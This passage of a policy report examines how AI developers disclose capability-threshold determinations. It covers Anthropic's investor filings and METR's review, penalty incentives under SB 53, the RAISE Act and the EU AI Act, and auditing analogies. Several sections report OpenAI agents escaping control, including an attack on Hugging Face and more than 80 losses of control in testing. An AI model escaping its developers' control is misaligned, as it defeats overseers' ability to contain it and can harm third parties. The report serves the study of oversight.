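| 26 October | No warning that the company might soon meet it | The company "may not identify" one until after it has occurred |
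| 2 November | The company "may imminently meet" the definition | It has "in the past not identified" one until afterwards |
| 10 November | The company has "made a determination that we have met this threshold" | Same acknowledgment as on 2 November |

Anthropic described late detection as a possibility in its first filing, but a week later it acknowledged to investors that late detection had already happened.

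In the last filing, Anthropic also dropped the sentence "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold". It said it had based its determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It was still assessing the data and the implications, it said. It did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

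Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day before the last filing. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. This is consistent with the filing, because the system card concerned one model, whereas the filing concerned the company's research as a whole and where it was heading.

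A company has good reason to act on expectations of an acceleration instead of waiting for benchmark scores to show it. The scores measure finished models, so by the time they show an acceleration, the research behind it is over and the company will apply its safeguards late. But outsiders can check an expectation only if they can see the forecasts behind it, and Anthropic had redacted those from METR's assessment.

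The immediate consequences are unclear. A heavily redacted risk report needs outside review only if it covers a model that crosses this threshold. If Anthropic expects only future models to cross it, the company could argue that no current model triggers the requirement. The next risk report, due by mid-February 2027, should show how Anthropic interprets the rule. The policy also lists what Anthropic plans to do at this level, such as logging all critical AI development and having AI search the logs for security threats.

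The acceleration may become harder to measure. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's tests of public models showed the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. With wider uncertainty, the judgment of whether the threshold has been crossed would depend more often on the burden of proof.

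### Shading, uncertainty or openness

Some of this record fits the prediction that developers judge close calls in their own favour. Anthropic made the definition harder to meet shortly before applying it, and told the public "less than a factor of 2" when it had called more than 2 plausible in its private report. The miscounted survey answer in February was also an error in the reassuring direction.

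Concern about competitors does not explain the August wording well. Rivals would have learned little more from "close to 2" than from "less than 2", and Anthropic let METR publish the 1.97 figure in November despite having the right to redact it. It's hard to see what a rival could have done with the number in August, though it may have become less sensitive by November.

Anthropic's conclusion that it had not crossed the threshold is easier to defend than the way it worded that conclusion. Most of the relevant METR researchers, who had seen the private evidence, also leaned toward that conclusion in July. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. An unbiased company could easily have reached the same conclusion, because the estimate was so close to 2 and the margin of error so wide. If Anthropic was biased anywhere, it was probably in how it publicly described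 the closeness of the call.

Anthropic also had less to lose from crossing the threshold than under its older policy, which included the pause commitment that GovAI describes. Crossing it now mainly leads to outside review, and METR was already doing one. Some investors may even welcome news that the threshold has been crossed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making AI that improves AI the company's core business plan.

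The case that Anthropic was unusually open rests on what it allowed METR to see. METR started work two days before Anthropic published the August report, and a company trying to mislead the public would be unlikely to invite an evaluator who could compare the two versions. The August report also disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credited the company with revealing a lot of alarming information it did not have to disclose.

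Most of the evidence against Anthropic also came from its own openness. If it had not given METR access, nobody outside the company would know about the 1.97 figure or the more candid private wording. The gap between other developers' private and public assessments may be larger or smaller, so this case can't show whether Anthropic is more or less candid than they are.

### Why the dates do not reveal the cause

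Anthropic changed its assessment from "may imminently meet" to "have met" in eight days. METR's investigation could have prompted the change. METR published its findings between the two amendments, but Anthropic must have read them earlier to redact them, so they could have influenced both amendments. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, which is consistent with METR having influenced Anthropic, but he may have reached them independently.

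Securities law could have had the same effect. Companies can be liable for misleading statements in share-offering documents, which gives their lawyers a reason to update a warning as soon as the staff's view changes. The November filings may also simply have been the next opportunity to update the warning. Rijo notes that the first amendment mainly updated the financial statements, so Anthropic could have added the new safety language to a filing it was already preparing.

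New data could also explain the change. Mowshowitz traces estimates that rose from at least 1.5 in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a system card for a Haiku model, and then to METR's 1.9. Part of the last increase came from adding unreleased models to the calculation, so it does not necessarily mean that research sped up that autumn. But Anthropic's staff could see those models' results as they arrived, and the company's forecasts may have risen with them.

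These causes could also have worked together, with new data changing the staff's minds, METR's questions leading them to examine the data sooner, and the share offering determining when they announced their conclusion. Dated copies of Anthropic's forecasts would help separate these causes. If the August forecasts already predicted a doubling, new data can't explain why the company waited until November. If the forecasts first predicted one in early November, there would be much less reason to suspect that the company deliberately delayed the announcement.

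## Lawsuits, penalties and the chance of detection

Anthropic may have changed its warnings to investors in November 2026 partly because misleading them in a share offering is expensive. Lawmakers could similarly try to make threshold determinations more honest by penalising developers that hide or misstate what they know. Whether this works depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of detection.

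### When silence pays

Let *C* be what a company loses by disclosing bad news, *F* the penalty for concealing it, and *d* the probability that a regulator discovers the concealment and proves it. A company that cares only about money stays silent whenever

*C* > *d* × *F*.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. The fine applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.37 million a day. OpenAI's finance chief reported that its annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, which is about $55 million a day, or $1 million every 26 minutes.

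The developer in an earlier example would lose $30 million by declaring that its model has crossed a threshold. If it has a one-in-three chance of paying the maximum fine for concealment, the expected fine is about $333,000. Even if it were certain to be fined $1 million, its decision would not change. For the expected fine to match the loss at the same odds, the fine would have to be $90 million, or the state would have to prove 90 separate violations. A fine of $60 million would be enough if the developer also had to bear the $30 million loss once the state caught it, because concealment would then avoid that loss only two times in three.

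Companies also lose business when customers and investors stop trusting them. In 2008, Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin estimated that American companies caught misstating their accounts lost over 7.5 times as much from damaged reputations as from legal penalties. At that ratio, a $1 million fine would cost $8.5 million in total, still far less than $30 million. But in a 2005 study of companies that broke environmental laws, Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found almost no reputational loss. Investors misled by false accounts demand better terms, whereas people harmed by a factory's pollution usually aren't its customers. Similarly, an AI developer that understates its model's hacking ability might lose business customers who fear attacks, but understating the risk of biological weapons mostly endangers people who aren't its customers.

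### What American securities law punishes

The main American rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers false statements of material facts and omissions that make a statement misleading. Investors who sue under it must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that the deception caused their loss.

The rule does not cover pure silence. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored a high-sulphur fuel oil, and its reports to investors did not discuss an international shipping regulation that was about to restrict that fuel. When Macquarie later announced that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell by 41%. An investor, Moab Partners, sued, arguing that SEC rules had required Macquarie to report the trend. According to Justia's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P* (2024), the Supreme Court held that failing to disclose required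 information cannot support a private suit under this part of the rule unless the omission makes something the company did say misleading.

The U.S. Supreme Court defined a pure omission as saying nothing in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"* explains. In the unraveling argument, by contrast, silence always has a meaning, because investors take it as a sign of the worst news. The Court left investors free to sue over half-truths and the SEC free to enforce its own disclosure rules, but a company that worries only about investors' suits is often safest saying nothing. If a developer tells investors that research has accelerated "by less than a factor of 2", a court has a statement to examine, which it may not have if the developer doesn't mention acceleration.

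Threshold determinations are mostly opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead investors if it doesn't mention that its lawyers disagree. By analogy, a developer could sincerely say that its model is below a threshold and still mislead investors by not mentioning that its own testers thought otherwise.

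A 1995 law gives public companies' forecasts extra protection from lawsuits. Investors generally can't win a suit over a forward-looking statement if the company gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors can't prove the company knew the statement was false. This safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, so it would not protect a prediction about AI progress in Anthropic's offering documents.

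Section 11 of the Securities Act also sets stricter rules for those documents. Buyers can sue over a false statement or a missing fact that the law required, without proving that the company intended to deceive them. Faegre Drinker notes that the Supreme Court contrasted this section with Rule 10b-5 in the Macquarie case. If a company sells 10 million shares at $50 and the price falls to $40 when the missing fact emerges, the buyers could claim up to $100 million.

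However, securities law protects only investors, and only against losses on their investments. A developer could badly misjudge a danger to the public without affecting its share price. Large class actions also usually depend on a public market price, which a privately held developer lacks.

### Does the threat of lawsuits make companies speak up?

Investors often sue when a share price falls suddenly, and early disclosure can limit their losses. Suppose a company learns news that will reduce its share price by $10, and investors buy a million shares a month. Buyers will have overpaid by $10 million if the company waits one month to disclose the news, and by $30 million if it waits three. But anything a company says can also be used as evidence against it. Researchers have therefore tested whether lawsuits lead companies to disclose more or less.

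Douglas Skinner's 1994 study of earnings disclosures by 93 NASDAQ companies between 1981 and 1990 supports the first possibility. Companies warned investors in advance of about 25% of large negative earnings surprises, but issued early disclosures before fewer than 10% of other earnings announcements. Skinner argued that managers wanted to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. These motives are hard to separate, since managers who don't warn investors of bad news may lose analysts' trust as well as face lawsuits.

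It is hard to tell whether early warnings prevent lawsuits, because companies with very bad news are more likely both to warn investors and to be sued. A simple comparison can therefore make warnings look harmful. In 2005, Laura Field, Michelle Lowry and Susan Shu tried to correct for this with a model in which disclosure and litigation could each affect the other. They found no evidence that disclosure triggers lawsuits and some evidence that it deters certain kinds. The deterrent effect disappeared when they used the methods of earlier studies, which ignored the two-way relationship.

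Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk studied 827 class actions that investors filed over disclosure between 1996 and 2005. They reported in 2009 that the companies gave investors less information after being sued, despite the 1995 law's protection for forecasts. Some companies may have found their troubled businesses harder to predict. But a manager who has seen an old forecast quoted in a complaint also has good reason to stop making forecasts.

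Changes in the law provide better tests because they alter the risk of lawsuits for many companies at once, including those that have done nothing wrong. In 2019, Joel Houston and colleagues compared affected companies with others before and after three legal events that raised or lowered this risk. Companies issued more earnings forecasts when the risk rose and fewer when it fell. The effect came mainly from forecasts of bad news, which supports Skinner's explanation.

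James Naughton and colleagues found a similar pattern that year in foreign companies whose shares traded both in the United States and abroad. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court stopped investors who had bought shares on foreign exchanges from suing under the main American fraud rule. A company with 90% of its trading abroad therefore lost much more of its exposure to lawsuits than one with 10%. The foreign companies disclosed less after the ruling, and the decline was larger for those whose risk of being sued fell more.

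Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang (2018) found the opposite for derivative suits, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf. Twenty-three American states adopted laws from 1989 onward that required shareholders to ask the board to sue before going to court themselves. Boards usually refuse, so these suits became harder to bring. Companies then issued more earnings forecasts, published more voluntary reports of important events, and wrote longer discussion sections in their annual reports.

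The kind of lawsuit probably explains much of this disagreement. In a class action over a share price, every month of delay can add to the damages. A derivative suit usually concerns how directors ran the company, so earlier disclosure does less to reduce the claim, and detailed disclosure may help shareholders prove it. Bourveau and colleagues also found that disclosure increased more where lawsuits had been more important in disciplining managers. Those managers may have offered information to reassure investors who could no longer easily sue.

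These results suggest that AI developers would report sooner if they faced a penalty for reporting late, and would say less if they faced one for statements that turn out to be wrong. The size of either effect is uncertain, because no study has tested penalties on AI developers and earnings are far easier to check afterwards than dangerous capabilities.

### How much misconduct comes to light

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much corporate fraud goes undetected, using the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Andersen's former clients had to hire new auditors, and regulators, investors and journalists examined them unusually closely. This scrutiny uncovered three times as much fraud at those companies as at others, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*.

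Suppose that 9% of the former Andersen clients and 3% of other companies were caught. If fraud was equally common in both groups and the extra scrutiny found all of it, ordinary scrutiny finds one fraud in three. If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, ordinary scrutiny finds a smaller share. The estimated share would be too low if Andersen's clients had committed more fraud than other companies. It also varies from 29% to 52% depending on what counts as fraud. Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in any year.

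The chance of detecting a misleading threshold determination is probably lower, because the disasters that would reveal one are so rare. Such a determination is also harder to prove, because the threshold is vague. If a regulator discovers a third of these cases but can prove only half of those, *d* is one in six.

Auditors and the SEC reveal a small share of known frauds. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traced who first exposed 216 frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Journalists and industry regulators also played important roles.

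Money makes employees more willing to come forward. Health care companies often bill the government, and under the False Claims Act a whistleblower can keep up to 30% of what the government recovers from a company that cheated it. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. Health care fraud may also be easier for staff to notice, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Coming forward is risky. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had left under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

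Inspections also encourage companies to report on themselves. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduces penalties for companies that find and disclose their own violations. In 2008, they found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement, such as an inspection, or if they received immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Enforcement raises the perceived chance of detection, and immunity reduces the legal risk of disclosing.

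Short and Toffel (2010) used data on American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to study whether companies kept their promises to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions or had poor compliance records. A safety framework is also a promise of self-policing. The results suggest that a law requiring frameworks will achieve little without regular inspection, and that developers who wrote them voluntarily may take them more seriously than those compelled by law.

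### What California requires

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large developer must publish a framework, describe how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds, and comply with the framework. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, although the law leaves it a lot of room in how it words the summaries.

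The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about the developer's compliance with its framework. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception should protect a careful developer that wrongly places a model below a threshold. It does not cover a sincere but unreasonable statement, such as a reassuring conclusion that an executive honestly believes after ignoring an obvious warning in the test results.

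The penalty for failing to follow a framework has no such exception. A developer that promised a test but forgot to run it could therefore be fined even though it acted in good faith.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fines. The Midas Project, which has accused OpenAI of two violations, can complain publicly but can't bring a case under this part of the law. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. With a $10 million fine and a one-in-three chance of having to pay it, the expected fine would have been about $3.3 million, which is more than a small cost of disclosure but less than the cost of delaying a major release by a month.

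Employees can help the state detect violations. SB 53 bars a developer from punishing covered employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

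These special protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who overhears that the company hid a test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards, and contractors lost the protection they had in earlier drafts. SB 53 also offers whistleblowers no reward. Even if it gave them 30% of the maximum fine, they would receive only $300,000, little compensation for losing a career at a leading AI company.

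The law does preserve evidence, because a developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years. It must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as its reasons for redacting allow. An investigator could later compare the two versions, much as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from models used internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so the office may learn of a danger that the public doesn't know about.

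### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the laws of California and Illinois, all of which rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The New York law lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline gives a developer less time to delay once it recognises that it has an incident to report.

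The European Union can impose far larger fines. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. The maximum is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for negligent as well as deliberate breaches. It can also demand documents and access to a model for its own evaluation, and fine a developer that refuses or supplies misleading information. These powers raise both *F* and *d*.

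For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion and a $30 million reason to stay silent, the maximum fines compare as follows:

| Law | Maximum fine for one violation | Chance of paying it that would make silence unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | None; even certainty is not enough |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | None; even certainty is not enough |
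| European Union, AI Act | $600 million | More than 5% |

The European figure is a maximum, and the Commission has to take the seriousness of the breach into account. If it would fine the same developer $60 million, the necessary chance rises to 50%. Many leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a voluntary EU code of practice on how to comply. The Commission considers a developer's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

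### Enforcement so far

Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have announced a fine under these laws by early December 2026. The Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months. In response to the Midas Project's February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law. The group accused OpenAI a second time in September, alleging that it had not published the risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

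The attack on Hugging Face in July exposed a gap in SB 53's reporting rules. The law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and property damage counts as catastrophic only above $1 billion. Late amendments to the bill limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. A deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators, who had agreed not to examine whether the company responded properly to what it knew.

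California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI on other grounds. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, but failed to follow its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law, so SB 53 could still be relevant to the case.

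Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. If other laboratories have had similar incidents, the suit may punish OpenAI partly because its victim noticed the incident.

According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI later told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. The case shows that one exposed incident can lead investigators to dozens more, so concealment is riskier for a company with several secrets than for one with a single secret.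 Many of the incidents may have been harmless, so their number alone doesn't show how much serious misconduct outsiders miss.

General consumer law may also be a larger financial threat than SB 53. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation with no overall cap, so 400 violations could bring $1 million in penalties. A court that counted each misled customer separately could impose far more. Florida sued OpenAI in June under its own law against deceptive practices and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, mentions reports in the autumn that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

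### Do legal duties make frameworks vaguer?

A developer that faces fines for breaking its own framework can reduce the risk by promising less. Suppose one company promises 100 hours of expert testing before each release, and another promises "appropriate" testing. If the first does 80 hours and the second does ten, only the first has clearly broken its framework, although it was more careful. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project described SB 53's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

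The good-faith exception strengthens this incentive. A developer that promises to judge whether a model is dangerous can defend an honest, reasonable mistake, but one that promises to act whenever a test score passes 80 has no equivalent defence if it fails to act, because the breach lies in its conduct rather than its statements. Deception law has a similar effect, since courts often treat a general claim such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague to mislead anyone. Rogers and Van Buskirk's results also suggest that companies retreat from statements that others can use against them.

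The evidence from AI frameworks is mixed. Anthropic dropped its firm commitment to pause weeks after SB 53 took effect, but it gave a reason unrelated to liability. It had also replaced several numerical rules with general duties before the bill existed. Stelling and colleagues found noncommittal wording across the industry in 2025. Liability may therefore preserve or worsen vague wording, but it can't be the original cause.

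But the law also gives developers some reasons to keep their promises strong and specific. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so weakening a promise attracts attention. Specific wording can also protect a developer. If a company promised 100 hours of testing and has records of 100 hours, it can easily show that it complied. Vague wording invites disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

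Researchers could test the effect by comparing the number of specific, checkable promises in each framework before and after January 2026. Developers with revenue below $500 million would make a useful comparison group because the duty to follow a framework does not apply to them. If the larger developers' wording became vaguer and the smaller developers' wording did not, liability would be a likely cause. With only about a dozen frameworks, the comparison could detect only a large change.

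California could stop developers from making their frameworks vaguer by specifying what a framework must contain. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the required level of detail among the choices the state still has to make as it implements SB 53. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules in September 2026, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory standards. If those standards named the tests developers must run, developers could no longer avoid liability by leaving those tests out of their frameworks.

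## Auditors and outside evaluators

A fine deters a developer only if someone can discover that its threshold determination was wrong and prove it. An auditor with access to the test results could do both, and might also stop the developer from publishing a wrong determination. Financial auditors have done a comparable job since 2004, checking what large American companies declare about their own financial controls.

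### Managers declare, auditors attest

Financial controls are procedures that catch mistakes and fraud, such as requiring a second employee to approve large payments. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapses of Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) of the act requires managers to state every year whether their company's controls are effective. They can't call the controls effective if they know of even one material weakness, a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error going uncaught. Managers must report a lesser flaw, called a significant deficiency, to the board's audit committee, but they need not disclose it to investors. Managers' own rating of a flaw's severity therefore determines whether they must disclose it publicly.

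Section 404(b) adds an attestation, in which the company's outside auditor tests the controls and publishes its own opinion of them. Small companies are exempt. Since April 2020, according to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2022), a company has needed an attestation if its publicly held shares are worth at least $700 million, or at least $75 million if its revenue is $100 million or more. Many newly listed companies are also exempt for up to five years.

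In 2021, auditors gave an unfavourable opinion in 5.8% of attestations, while 38.4% of the companies that reported without an auditor admitted that their controls were ineffective. Companies without an attestation are mostly small and often can't afford enough trained accountants, and that shortage is the most common problem in unfavourable reports. The gap therefore doesn't mean that auditors make companies less candid.

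Auditors found ineffective controls at 28.4% of companies getting their first attestation, almost five times the overall rate. Some of these companies had probably outgrown their old systems, but others may have had problems for years that only an auditor noticed.

Managers and auditors rarely disagree in public. Audit Analytics counted 1,595 unfavourable management reports for 2021, of which 1,398 came from companies without an auditor's attestation. That leaves 197, and auditors issued exactly 197 unfavourable opinions. Managers and auditors evidently settle their differences before they publish, so researchers need private records to see whether the auditor changed anything.

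Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham obtained such records from audit firms for the first years of the rule, covering clients with revenue of up to $1 billion. In a 2011 paper, they reported that auditors had found about three quarters of the flaws that companies had not yet fixed, usually by testing the controls rather than by finding an error in the accounts. Auditors often rated a flaw as more serious than managers had.

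Managers might have searched harder if no auditor had been coming, and the data leave out flaws that they found and repaired during the year. The three-quarters figure therefore overstates how much companies would miss on their own. The auditors' higher severity ratings are harder to dismiss, because managers already knew about those flaws and had judged them less serious.

Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) estimated the effects of exempting small companies from the attestation. Exempt companies saved about $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some reported effective controls when their controls were probably ineffective, and because they did not fix the problems, they earned an estimated $719 million less afterwards. Their share prices also took longer to reflect the weaknesses, which delayed a $935 million fall in market value. The delay mostly moved money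 from people who bought the shares before the fall to people who sold them, so the $719 million is the better figure to compare with the savings. That figure depends on the researchers' estimate of which companies misreported, since nobody audited the controls.

### Weaknesses that nobody reported

Auditor attestation still misses many control weaknesses. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that restated their accounts to correct errors caused by weak controls. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness in their control reports for the years of the errors. The others had called their controls effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that reported a weakness fell over the study period.

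Companies may report more than a third of all weaknesses. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to weaknesses that never lead to a restatement. Suppose that 200 companies have weak controls and half of them report it. Those that do also tend to fix the problem, so only ten of them later restate, compared with 21 of the others. A researcher who looks only at the 31 companies that restated will find that 32% had reported weak controls, although the true figure for all 200 is 50%. Hindsight also makes a weakness look more obvious than it was.

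The differences between companies are better evidence that incentives matter. Companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they needed to raise money or paid their auditor more for other services, such as tax advice. They were more likely to report one if the auditor had put in more effort, or if either the auditor or the managers had recently changed. New managers have less reason to defend the old controls. Similarly, executives with shorter tenures recorded larger goodwill write-downs.

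In a 2015 sequel with Biyu Wu, Sarah Rice and David Weber found no sign that companies were penalized more after a restatement if they had failed to report their weaknesses beforehand. Investor lawsuits and the dismissal of managers and auditors were actually more common at companies that had reported them. One explanation is that a manager who has publicly admitted a weakness can't later claim not to have known about it. An AI developer that publishes doubts about its safeguards may run the same risk if something goes wrong.

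The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the 2002 act created to inspect audit firms, examined 309 audits of controls and accounts in its 2010 inspections. In 46 of them (15%), the auditor had given an opinion on the controls without enough evidence to support it.

### How auditors decide what is material

Auditors who find an error in the accounts before publication ask the company to correct it. If managers refuse, the auditor has to decide whether the error is small enough to waive, meaning leave uncorrected. Keune and Johnstone (2012), in *Materiality Judgments and the Resolution of Detected Misstatements*, studied errors from 2003 to 2006. Managers are under more pressure to waive material errors when many analysts follow their company. Auditors paid higher fees were less likely to allow such waivers, as were audit committees with more financial expertise.

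A larger audit fee pays for more hours of work, and a larger audit puts more of the auditor's reputation at risk. This may explain the result on fees, even though a large fee also gives the auditor more to lose by annoying the client. Fees for other services don't pay for audit hours or put the auditor's reputation at risk, which may be why Rice and Weber found that higher non-audit fees went with less candour.

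Before starting work, an auditor also has to choose how large an error must be to matter. Outsiders rarely see this figure. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2019), in *Auditors’ Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, obtained it from PCAOB inspection files for 2,150 clients of the eight largest firms between 2005 and 2015. They found that 5% of pre-tax income was the most common benchmark, but that auditors did not simply apply it. A client's income, revenue and assets together explained about 90% of the variation in the dollar amounts.

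Suppose a company earns $100 million before tax and an auditor could reasonably set the materiality threshold anywhere between $3 million and $8 million. At $8 million, the auditor can test fewer transactions because it only needs to be confident of catching errors larger than that. Choudhary and colleagues found that auditors who set thresholds near the top of the normal range worked fewer hours, charged less and proposed smaller corrections. In extreme cases, their clients were also more likely to restate their accounts later. The PCAOB chooses riskier audits to inspect, so the sample is not typical, although the researchers' checks suggest that this did not distort the results much.

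An evaluator testing an AI model makes a similar choice when it decides how much elicitation is enough, and it can save money in the same way.

### The Gujarat trial

In most audits, the company being checked pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters in a randomised trial published in 2013. The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit several times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory used to choose its own auditor and negotiate the price.

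The researchers took 473 factories and randomly assigned about half to a new system for two years, while the rest kept the old one. The new system worked as follows:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could no longer choose a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of doing the measurements properly.
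3. Independent technicians revisited a random sample of factories soon after the audit and took the same measurements again.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technicians' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the technicians' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors invented a plausible number instead of measuring.

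Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the factories where someone other than the factory had chosen and paid them. The old system's false reports therefore can't have come only from incompetent or unusually dishonest audit firms. In response, the factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest ones.

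The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show exactly how much each contributed. A simple calculation suggests why they work well together. Suppose an auditor makes $20,000 a year from a factory and expects to keep it as a client for five years. If an honest bad report makes the factory 40 percentage points more likely to leave, honesty costs the auditor $40,000 on average. With a one-in-five chance of a second measurement, the penalty for lying would have to be $200,000 to offset that loss. If the factory can't choose its auditor, an honest report doesn't lose the auditor any business, and a much smaller penalty is enough to deter lying.

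AI audits will be harder to check than pollution audits. Technicians can remeasure a chimney's emissions a week later and expect a similar reading, but evaluators still disagree about how to measure whether a model would help a novice make a weapon. A second team could, however, rerun automated tests on the same model fairly easily, which would at least catch an evaluator that had not done the work.

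### Inspecting the auditors

Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies whose shares trade in the United States to test whether the threat of inspection improves audits. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, is supposed to inspect these companies' auditors, but some countries refused to let its inspectors in. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect reported more material weaknesses and gave more warnings that a client might not survive, and their clients' profits showed fewer signs of manipulation. These differences did not exist before the inspections began, so lasting differences between the countries are unlikely to explain them.

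Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) found a similar effect within the United States. When inspectors criticised an auditor's work on controls more often, the auditor later gave unfavourable opinions more often, including to clients whose accounts did contain errors. Inspectors can make an audit more honest without learning the truth about the company themselves, because they only have to check whether the auditor collected enough evidence.

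### METR's access at Anthropic

Outside testers have examined AI models for years, usually shortly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says such tests can confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them. But tests of a finished model come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that they could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. It concluded that outsiders need to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

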